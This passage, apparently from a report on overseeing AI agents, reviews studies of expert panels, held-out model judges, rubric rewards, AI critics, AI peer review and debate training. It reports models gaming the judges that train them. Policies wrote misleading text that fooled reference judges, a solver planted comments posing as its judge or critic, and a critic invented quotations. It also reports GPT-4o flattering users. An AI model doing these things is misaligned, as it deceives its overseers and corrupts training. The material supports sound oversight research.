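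For their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored, with strong confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best language model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. Because these pairs are unusually clear cases, experts would agree much less often on proposals picked at random.

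The recorded discussions help explain the differences. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct such mistakes. But another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from how researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality. Reading more carefully will not settle those disagreements. The discussions also could not reveal a mistaken expectation that everyone shared, since nobody would have disagreed about it.

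Given these results, a panel's overall preference is more trustworthy than its verdict on a single piece of work. The results also suggest that developers should ask evaluators how confident they are and why, since a score alone can hide a misreading.

### When the experts were overruled

Even a good panel has no effect if the developer ignores it. One example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The company began releasing the update to ChatGPT users on 24 April and started to withdraw it four days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

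OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed a model update before releasing it. Automatic tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model reported that its behaviour felt "slightly off". They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update because of the favourable data, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

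The favourable user data was weaker evidence than it looked, because the trial judged the model partly by the same kind of ratings used to train it. The update had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Even if none of the users in the trial had contributed to the training data, they probably shared other users' liking for agreeable answers, so they were likely to approve of the model whether or not it had improved.

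The expert testers were more independent in that they compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles instead of reporting whether they had enjoyed the conversation. But they could only advise. After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking a release over qualitative concerns, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and add tests for sycophancy.

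If any one tester on the panel could veto a release, false alarms would block many good updates. Suppose ten testers each object to 10% of good updates, independently of one another. About 65% of those updates would draw at least one objection, and the company would probably start to ignore the panel again. A more workable rule would be to delay the release until someone has investigated the objection. In April 2025, that might have meant collecting conversations in which the model seemed off, looking for what they had in common, and writing a test for it.

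Giving a panel authority can also gradually make it less independent. If a developer revises a model until the panel stops objecting, the developer is selecting for the panel's approval, and the panel's errors begin to shape the model just as the training reviewers' errors did. The final verdict should then come from people who have not seen the earlier versions and whose objections did not guide the revisions.

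## Model judges kept apart from training

Human experts are too slow and expensive to grade an agent's outputs throughout training, but language models can grade thousands at every stage. Developers can train a policy against one model judge, have other judges score the same outputs, and plot both sets of scores as training proceeds. As long as the policy is learning things that any competent judge would value, the curves should rise together. If the training judge's scores keep climbing after the held-out judges' scores have levelled off or started to fall, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge's mistakes. Curves that stay together are much weaker evidence that it isn't, because the judges may share the same mistakes.

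Researchers have tried held-out model judges on policies they trained against another judge, so the evidence on optimisation is more direct than most evidence on research agents. But the policies answered medical and scientific questions, solved school mathematics problems or followed chat instructions, and none of them did research.

### The original experiment

The method goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It picked the better response in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model's scores counted as correct by definition, so any gap between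 the two scores was an error in the smaller model.

The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started as. When the researchers generated n responses and kept the one with the highest score, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it is back where it started. For reinforcement learning the formula was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more rating data gave better gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes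 that later work found a similar rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model.

It matters that the gold score fell instead of levelling off, because if a rating were just quality plus independent, normally distributed error, choosing higher-rated outputs would always improve quality, though by less than the ratings rose. Gao and colleagues think the fall came mainly from outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout that data, so the reward model would keep scoring them higher even when extra length no longer helped.

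However, the gold model could itself be wrong, and the experiment could not reveal its errors. Gao and colleagues also warn that similarities between reward models might make their results a poor guide to training on human ratings.

An answer key avoids this problem. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small models on school mathematics against judges that saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's results on 200 held-out problems before and after 150 training steps.

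| Size of training judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The largest of these judges limited the damage but did not produce a measurably better policy. The policy did have room to improve, since its accuracy rose by about five points when Wang rewarded it for correct answers instead. One wrong answer the judge accepted was right at every step except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

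### A panel for rubric rewards

Medical advice and research plans rarely come with an answer key, so researchers use a reference panel instead. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the kind of reward that Goel and colleagues used for research plans. Each prompt has its own rubric, and criterion k in the rubric has a weight w_k. The judge sets g_k to 1 if it thinks the criterion describes the response and to 0 if not. The training reward is

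R = [Σ w_k g_k (over positive weights) + Σ |w_k|(1 − g_k) (over negative weights)] / Σ |w_k|

A positive weight marks something the response should do, and a negative weight marks a fault that the response earns points by avoiding. The reward therefore runs from 0 to 1. All the weights were positive in these experiments.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the model's responses on the same rubrics, but the panel's grades were never used as rewards.

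A simple gap between the judge's score and the panel's would include mistakes that the judge was already making before training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore look only at criteria that the judge credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. Here is an invented example with one response to a medical question:

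| Criterion | Weight | Judge, last checkpoint | Judge, now | Panel members who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likely cause | 5 | Met | Met | 3 |
| Recommends a blood test | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| Explains why the test is needed | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Lists three warning signs | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 |
| Gives the right dose | 5 | Not met | Not met | 0 |

The training reward has risen from 5/20 to 15/20. The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10, and the panel unanimously rejects only the explanation, which has a weight of 3. The exploitation rate is therefore 3/10, or 30%. The warning signs don't count toward it because one panel member accepted them. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 50%. The study calculated its rates by pooling these weights over 300 test prompts in each field.

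| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 65% rate leaves out everything the judge had credited earlier, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the policy's reward was unearned. The rate could also rise simply because real improvement slows down, which makes the judge's errors a larger share of the new credit. In science, most of the weak judge's new credit was already wrong at the first measurement, so training somewhat raised a rate that was already high.

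Other measurements support the main finding. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then levelled off, while the training reward kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians and a different model as grader, this policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 but fell to 0.277 by step 450, when the policy trained with the strong judge had reached 0.316. Exploitation of the weak medical judge also grew by about 25 points when the policy had 14 or 32 billion parameters.

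The results for the strong judge are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. On an agreement scale where 100 is perfect, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong training judge 80, and the weak one 75 to 76. The panel was no better than the strong judge on this test, so it may have been wrong in some of the 15–28% of cases that count as exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they require a unanimous rejection, but this holds only if the three models seldom make the same mistake. The comparison with experts also used responses from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained to satisfy a judge.

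### When the panel uses the same rubric

With the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's score rose together. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three panel models compare the trained policy's medical answers with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

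About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria for including something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and only 9% to criteria for avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the policy went from meeting 28% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 43%, while its score on the avoidance criteria fell from 52% to 50%. Its answers became nearly three times as long. Judges without the rubric gave it a higher average score for completeness after training (5.6 out of 7, up from 4.6), but lower scores for factual correctness (4.9 to 4.0), conciseness (5.7 to 2.8) and overall quality (4.9 to 3.9).

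A panel that applies a rubric perfectly can confirm only that a response meets the rubric. If the rubric's author forgot to penalise padding, even capable judges who follow it will overlook padding. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, likewise separates errors in the judge from errors in the rubric, since a better judge fixes only the first. The human experts in Goel and colleagues' study did not work from the training rubrics alone, and they noticed that the trained model's research plans had become needlessly complicated.

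The instructions given to the judges without rubrics may have exaggerated the difference. They asked for a conciseness score and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Correctness scores also depended on the number of false claims, so a longer answer would lose more points even if the same proportion of its claims were false. In a separate analysis, answers that met more of the criteria for including particular content contained more false claims, but the proportion of their claims that were false was no higher. The trained policy was certainly wordier, but the evidence that its individual sentences had become less reliable is weak.

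### A policy that fooled the reference judge too

A policy may also learn tricks that work on the held-out judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. Their "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge. Smaller models learned to judge from its scores on about 164,000 responses. Some gave a score immediately, while others also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

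Policies trained with non-reasoning judges reached nearly the highest possible training reward while their scores from the gold judge collapsed, a familiar pattern. This happened with judges of every size, though later with larger ones. With reasoning judges of four and eight billion parameters, the gold judge's scores rose along with the training reward, fastest after 700 to 1,000 training steps. From these curves alone, the reasoning judges appeared to have solved the problem.

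The researchers then read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies. Instead of doing what users asked, the policy consistently produced misleading text that led judges to rate it highly. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target this behaviour, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The gold judge was poorly suited to catch the trick because it had supplied the labels and reasoning from which the training judges learned. They probably inherited some of its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit those weaknesses in a training judge could also exploit them in the gold judge. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues fits this explanation. When they trained reasoning judges without showing them the gold judge's reasoning, the policies still learned to exploit the training judges, but the scores the gold judge gave the policies fell.

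A more independent test came from Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. It uses different prompts, and GPT-4.1 had played no part in labelling the data or training the judges. The policy still scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of several much stronger models, but only 39.1% on a set of hard prompts. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared responses in pairs, produced similarly misleading outputs and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. The trick therefore worked on a judge other than the gold judge and its copies, although OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and the gold judge, so the two may share weaknesses. The training did not always produce this result, as policies that started from two other models scored lower on the benchmark.

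Testing the judges on ordinary outputs did not predict these results. The largest judge that did not reason agreed with the gold judge slightly more (87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect) than the smallest successful reasoning judge (85.9), yet the two had opposite effects on the gold judge's scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved, because telling good responses from bad ones across many prompts is easier than choosing the best response to one prompt.

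### How much a mixed panel adds

Using judges from several developers should make it harder for one trick to fool them all, but the judges still share many errors, which limits the benefit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine model judges. By the usual formula for correlated evaluators, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges like them could never raise that figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

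Those panels judged outputs that nobody had optimised to fool them. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested the harder case of a model trained to get its answers accepted. The model, which had four billion parameters, answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and learned to produce more answers like the ones it had accepted. Zhou used an answer format that suppressed reasoning so that the model would make many errors, and accuracy stayed at about 20%. The table gives each judge's false positive rate before and after this training.

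| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures show how a held-out judge can mislead a developer. Across right and wrong answers combined, the training judge's acceptance rate rose by about 20 percentage points and Gemma's by about 12. A developer who trusted Gemma would have noticed some reward hacking but concluded that more than half of the apparent improvement was real, when in fact none of it was. Llama would have been a better choice because its acceptance rate rose by only about five points, but a developer without an answer key could not have known that.

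Zhou added the panel to the training reward, training a policy to satisfy all three judges at once. The share of the policy's wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by the 14-billion-parameter judge, which still had no part in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

Changing how a judge works can help more than adding judges. Zhou had a judge write down its own answer before using the answer it was grading. Its false positive rate was 1.2%, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer. But the judge has to be able to solve the problem. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) makes the same point in its title, and in Zhou's programming test the method made the weakest judge worse. It is also unclear how to apply the method to a research plan, which has no single right answer to write down first.

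### Wear on a reused panel

Model judges cost little to run, so developers can consult a panel of them hundreds of times during a project. As with a human panel, the panel becomes less independent of the agent each time its scores influence a developer's choice. This happens even if the agent never receives the scores as a reward, for instance when a developer uses them to choose checkpoints, adjust training settings or rewrite rubrics.

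Part of this problem is ordinary overfitting to a fixed set of test prompts. As *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) explains, if a developer tests k models on n examples and chooses the models without looking at earlier results, the largest error in the measured scores is on the order of √(log k / n). If each choice can depend on earlier results, the error can be as large as √(k/n). With 100 models and 1,000 prompts, these expressions give about 0.07 and 0.32. The second is a worst case, and the paper shows that a test set can be reused more times when the models make similar mistakes, as successive checkpoints of one policy probably do.

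Fresh prompts solve this part of the problem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers an alternative, a "reusable holdout" that limits what the developer learns from each test. This method reports the result from the training data unless the held-out result is clearly different, in which case it reports the held-out result with noise added.

Neither remedy helps if the developer has selected for errors in the judges themselves. If all three panel members overrate long answers, they will overrate them on new prompts too. Zhou found that this effect can be strong even without training. When a judge chose the program it rated highest from 16 for each problem, the gap between the share of chosen programs it accepted and the share that passed their tests grew from 20 points to 59, while the true pass rate barely changed. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints probably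 does little harm, because making one choice for all the prompts is a much weaker form of selection. Hundreds of design decisions could do considerably more harm, though none of these studies measured how quickly a panel becomes less reliable with repeated use.

Developers can keep the panel in reserve by using a different signal to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs only the policy and the rubrics. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each prompt, and measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the weak judge's training reward kept rising almost to the end. But the signal depends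 on the rubric, so it cannot reveal what the rubric omits.

The final comparison still needs a fresh panel, as it does with human evaluators. Its members should not have labelled data for the training judges, and at least some should grade new prompts without the rubric.

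## How AI critics are trained and what they find

An AI critic points out specific flaws in an output, which a reviewer can check before reaching a verdict. With only a score from a held-out judge, the developer has to work out what, if anything, is wrong. Developers could give critics to the reviewers whose verdicts train an agent, or to the people who assess its finished work.

### When a stated flaw is easy to check

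OpenAI asked ChatGPT for a program that would open files only from a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether a file's path began with that name. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code, found that a file in a directory with a similar name would also pass the check. A programmer who had missed this can confirm it in seconds by imagining a file in "/safedir2". Without help, the programmer would have to think of every way around the check before approving the program.

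Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compare this with a familiar idea in computer science, that checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. In one of their test tasks, a model had to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that every clause was true. A critic can refute a wrong answer by naming one false clause, and a reviewer can check that clause without looking at the others.

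A critic's silence proves much less, because the critic may have missed something. Some criticisms are also as hard to assess as the work itself. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan for solving climate change, which raises economic questions that may depend on climate predictions. Other flaws are hard to put into words or are spread over many places, like some bugs in large programs. Research can have any of these flaws. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a table contradicts the text, but assessing the criticism that a result won't carry over to larger models may take as much judgement as assessing the study.

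### Learning to criticise by imitation

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained each of their models to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story, to estimate whether such a summary had a flaw, and to describe the flaw. Because the same model wrote and criticised summaries, the critic had the same knowledge as the writer. The models learned to criticise by imitating critiques that people had written.

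People then looked for flaws in summaries of longer passages, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the best model. With this help they found about 50% more flaws, though the largest increase was in minor ones. To check whether people were accepting false criticisms, the researchers included summaries whose writers had deliberately added a flaw that was hard to detect. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. The critic therefore led people to more real flaws without making their criticisms noticeably less reliable.

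A critic may also leave out flaws that it can detect. To test for this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first kept the summary that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. The second had the model criticise both summaries, asked a person how severe each valid criticism was, and kept the summary with the less severe criticism. If the first method picks better summaries, the model is detecting flaws that its critiques leave out.

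The first method did better on summaries and logical formulas, while the second did better on addition and reading comprehension. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of summaries, but the difference between the two methods stayed about the same. Some of that difference may not reflect unstated flaws, since a model could associate a writing style with careless writers without detecting any particular mistake. Still, a developer could ask a critic for both criticisms and an overall estimate, and look more closely at work that gets a poor estimate but no convincing criticism.

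### Training a critic on approval

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF. This made the critic a reviewer-optimized model too, and it could have learned to impress its raters with convincing but imaginary bugs. To make that harder, most of the training used programs with a known bug:

1. A contractor inserted subtle bugs into a program that ChatGPT had written, and described each one as if reviewing the code. The contractor also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this.
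2. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made up of the contractor's own descriptions. The contractor rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it found the inserted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it included a trivial or invented one, and how good it was overall.
3. OpenAI used the overall ratings to train the critic, a model from the GPT-4 family, by the usual RLHF method.

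Contractors agreed with one another more often when they had a known bug to look for, and critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests. But after reinforcement learning, the critic tended to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

A longer critique is more likely to include any given bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance after training. They generated 28 critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest value of

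r + λn

Here r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ sets how strongly to favour longer critiques. With a higher λ, the critiques report more real bugs but also more false ones. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training a model, because finding out would have required collecting new ratings and repeating RLHF for each setting.

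OpenAI researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's outputs. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review a program. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on programs with mistakes ChatGPT had made. The second figure is better evidence about ordinary errors, but a contractor had already noticed each of those mistakes, so the test left out errors that human reviewers had missed.

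Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques also did better than contractors working alone, winning 60% of comparisons. They often deleted comments but added them less often. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer trivial or invented problems, though still more than critiques by people working alone.

OpenAI also tested whether the critic could find errors that a person had missed, by running it on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Most of this data was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the output's quality. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" outputs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only outputs that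 the critic had flagged, and reading the critique may have swayed the reviewers. Even so, the critic probably found real errors that OpenAI would otherwise have rewarded.

Critics were much less useful on hard programming problems. McAleese and colleagues sampled many ChatGPT solutions to competition problems until they had one working and one failing solution to each problem. They gave contractors 20 minutes to tell the two apart without running them. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers suspect this was because they had needed many attempts to find the solutions but gave the critic only one attempt at each. An agent trained at length against a critic that reads each output once might have a similar advantage.

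### AI reviews of published science

More recent critics can review whole papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers could read each paper's supplementary files and code and search the web. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms. They decided whether each criticism was correct, how significant the correct ones were, and whether those with at least marginal significance had enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

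| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to be more significant. Significance is the least certain of the three measures, since pairs of scientists rating the same criticism agreed on it only 60% of the time, compared with 86% for correctness.

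The last column probably overstates how well the AI reviewers did. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, which encouraged them to leave out small points, while human reviews averaged almost nine. The scientists judged that 544 of the best human reviewers' criticisms met all three standards, compared with 259 of GPT-5.2's. An author would probably learn more from the best human reviewer's whole review than from GPT-5.2's, even if a larger share of the human review was minor.

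Some of the false criticisms claimed that a paper had left out something it contained. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper explained the correction and gave the equation for it. The scientists commented on 37 cases like this and complained 54 times about AI reviewers that ignored the norms of a field. For example, GPT-5.2 asked particle physicists to publish details of their analysis that researchers at CERN normally keep internal. A reviewer can check the first kind of criticism against the paper in a few minutes, but recognising the second kind takes experience in the field. If nobody catches these errors, training on the resulting verdicts will penalise good work.

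The scientists also described strengths, especially the AI reviewers' attention to statistics and their reading of code. In a quantum physics paper, GPT-5.2 found that the main formula did not clearly match the algorithm and the code. The scientist who assessed this criticism was impressed and said that checking code takes too long to do regularly. This kind of reading can find some of the mismatches that audits of code and logs are meant to find.

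Kim and colleagues also built a benchmark for newer models, using a model judge in place of the scientists. With a limit of five criticisms, GPT-5.4 raised 27% of the good points that human reviewers had made, and Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39%. With a limit of 15, GPT-5.4 raised 42%. The benchmark also measures what share of a model's criticisms are good, but its judge looks lenient, since it approved 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms while the scientists in the main study approved 60%.

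### How much AI reviewers repeat one another

AI critics from different developers often make the same points, though several should find more flaws than one. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper, and counted a match if both made the same point about the same part of the paper. About 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

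Part of this sevenfold difference exists because the human reviews were longer. Two AI reviews with four criticisms each form 16 pairs, so a 21% match rate means about three matches. If no criticism matches more than one other, each AI reviewer shares about three of its four criticisms with the other. Two human reviews with nine criticisms each form 81 pairs, so a 3% rate means two or three matches, or somewhat more than a quarter of each reviewer's criticisms. By this rough calculation, AI reviewers repeat one another about three times as much as human reviewers do.

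Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel looks more useful than adding a second or third. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing the human reviewers raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of a given human reviewer's points, about the same as another human did (26%). All three AI reviewers together raised only 46%.

An agent that learned to avoid one AI critic's usual complaints would probably avoid many of the other critics' complaints too, so a mixed panel of critics may offer less protection than its size suggests. However, critics that make the same criticisms may still miss different flaws.

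### A trial on 22,977 submissions

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) tried AI reviews on a much larger scale at its 2026 conference. All 22,977 papers that reached full review received one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score, in addition to their human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system examined each paper in five stages, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The system wrote all the reviews in less than a day, for less than a dollar each.

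To measure what the system could find, the researchers had a language model make 783 altered versions of papers from the previous year's conference, each with one planted error. They compared the system with a model that reviewed each paper in response to a single prompt.

| What the planted error affected | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's story, including how it frames the problem | 35% | 67% |
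| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluation of the method | 52% | 75% |
| Technical correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance, including the relation to earlier work | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

The stages helped, but the final review left out some errors that an earlier stage had found. The stage devoted to significance found 53% of the significance errors, while the final review mentioned only 45%. A developer using such a system for checking should therefore keep the notes from each stage.

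A model also graded whether each review had found the planted error. The test did not include human reviewers. It measured missed errors but not false alarms, so a system could have scored better by raising many more objections without being more useful.

The survey by Biswas and colleagues gives some idea of the false alarms. It received 5,834 responses from authors and committee members, with about a third of the responses rating AI reviews and the rest rating human ones. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for finding technical errors. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22). The survey was voluntary, and authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

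Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. A critique improves a training reward only if it changes a verdict, and the survey could not show whether these changes were for the better. If members relied too heavily on the AI review, some of the changes would be for the worse.

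### Errors that training selects to escape notice

None of these studies tested critics on an agent trained to get past them. CriticGPT's results on "flawless" data come closest, because ChatGPT had learned from the ratings of similar contractors, and one such contractor had already missed its errors. But the critic was not used in ChatGPT's training, so that training did not favour errors the critic would miss.

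A critic's success on planted errors could be a poor guide to how well it catches the errors of an agent trained to satisfy reviewers. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of two kinds of planted error, and the critic catches 90% of the first kind and 38% of the second, or 64% overall. If training on the critic's verdicts leaves the agent making only errors of the second kind, the critic will catch 38% of them. The critic would still score 64% on the original test, so a developer who relied on that test would not see the problem.

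Saunders and colleagues raised a similar doubt about their finding that larger models were better at criticising their own summaries. They did not know whether this would still hold if reinforcement learning trained both the writer and the critic. McAleese and colleagues said the ideal test would compare models trained on ratings from contractors who had a critic's help with models trained on ratings from contractors who did not. They did not run it because it was too expensive, and they warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases into the ratings.

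No published study appears to have trained an agent on the verdicts of human reviewers helped by an AI critic, or on any kind of reviewer's verdicts about research papers.

### Training against a critic and a model judge

The closest experiment uses a model judge and mathematics problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model both to solve problems and to act as a critic, arguing that the answers were wrong. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, read each answer and the critic's argument, then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes accepting the answer, and the critic's was the share rejecting it.

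Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Its most common trick was to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. By the time training was 30% complete, it did this in about 90% of its answers. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained accurate much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

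| Training | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

The critic learned from its reward to attack correct solutions, even when it was instructed to confirm them. Without a length limit, it soon won almost every time by writing long critiques that persuaded the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the contest balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solver's answer. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts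 more reliable, though the reply was often aggressive too.

The critic also had to learn alongside the solver. In preliminary experiments, a ready-made critic that stayed fixed during training was no better than no critic. This suggests that training one good critic and then using it unchanged for the rest of a long training run may not work well.

Arcadia Alignment got a more encouraging result for fixed critics, but using selection instead of training. Its researchers had a weak judge pick the best of up to 20 solutions to each problem. On a set of programming problems, when the judge picked alone, accuracy fell as the number of solutions grew. Adding an unoptimised critic removed this effect, and also optimising the critic made little difference. The study covered only 28 questions in three fields. Selection also works on one question at a time, so unlike training in the DeepMind experiment,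 it cannot teach the solver a trick that fools the judge on every question.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that critics reliably helped a weak model judge only if they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Developers can test whether a critic is better than the judge on programs and puzzles that have known answers. This would be much harder to test on research proposals, where the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed with one another barely more often than chance.

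## Whether critiques make reviewers more accurate

A critique corrects a mistaken verdict only if the critic finds the flaw and the reviewer believes the criticism and changes the verdict. Most tests of critics measure only whether they find flaws. A critic can also make a reviewer less accurate, because the reviewer may believe a false criticism and change a correct verdict.

The studies below show how reviewers use AI help on work that nobody had optimised to get past them.

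### Finding a flaw and acting on it

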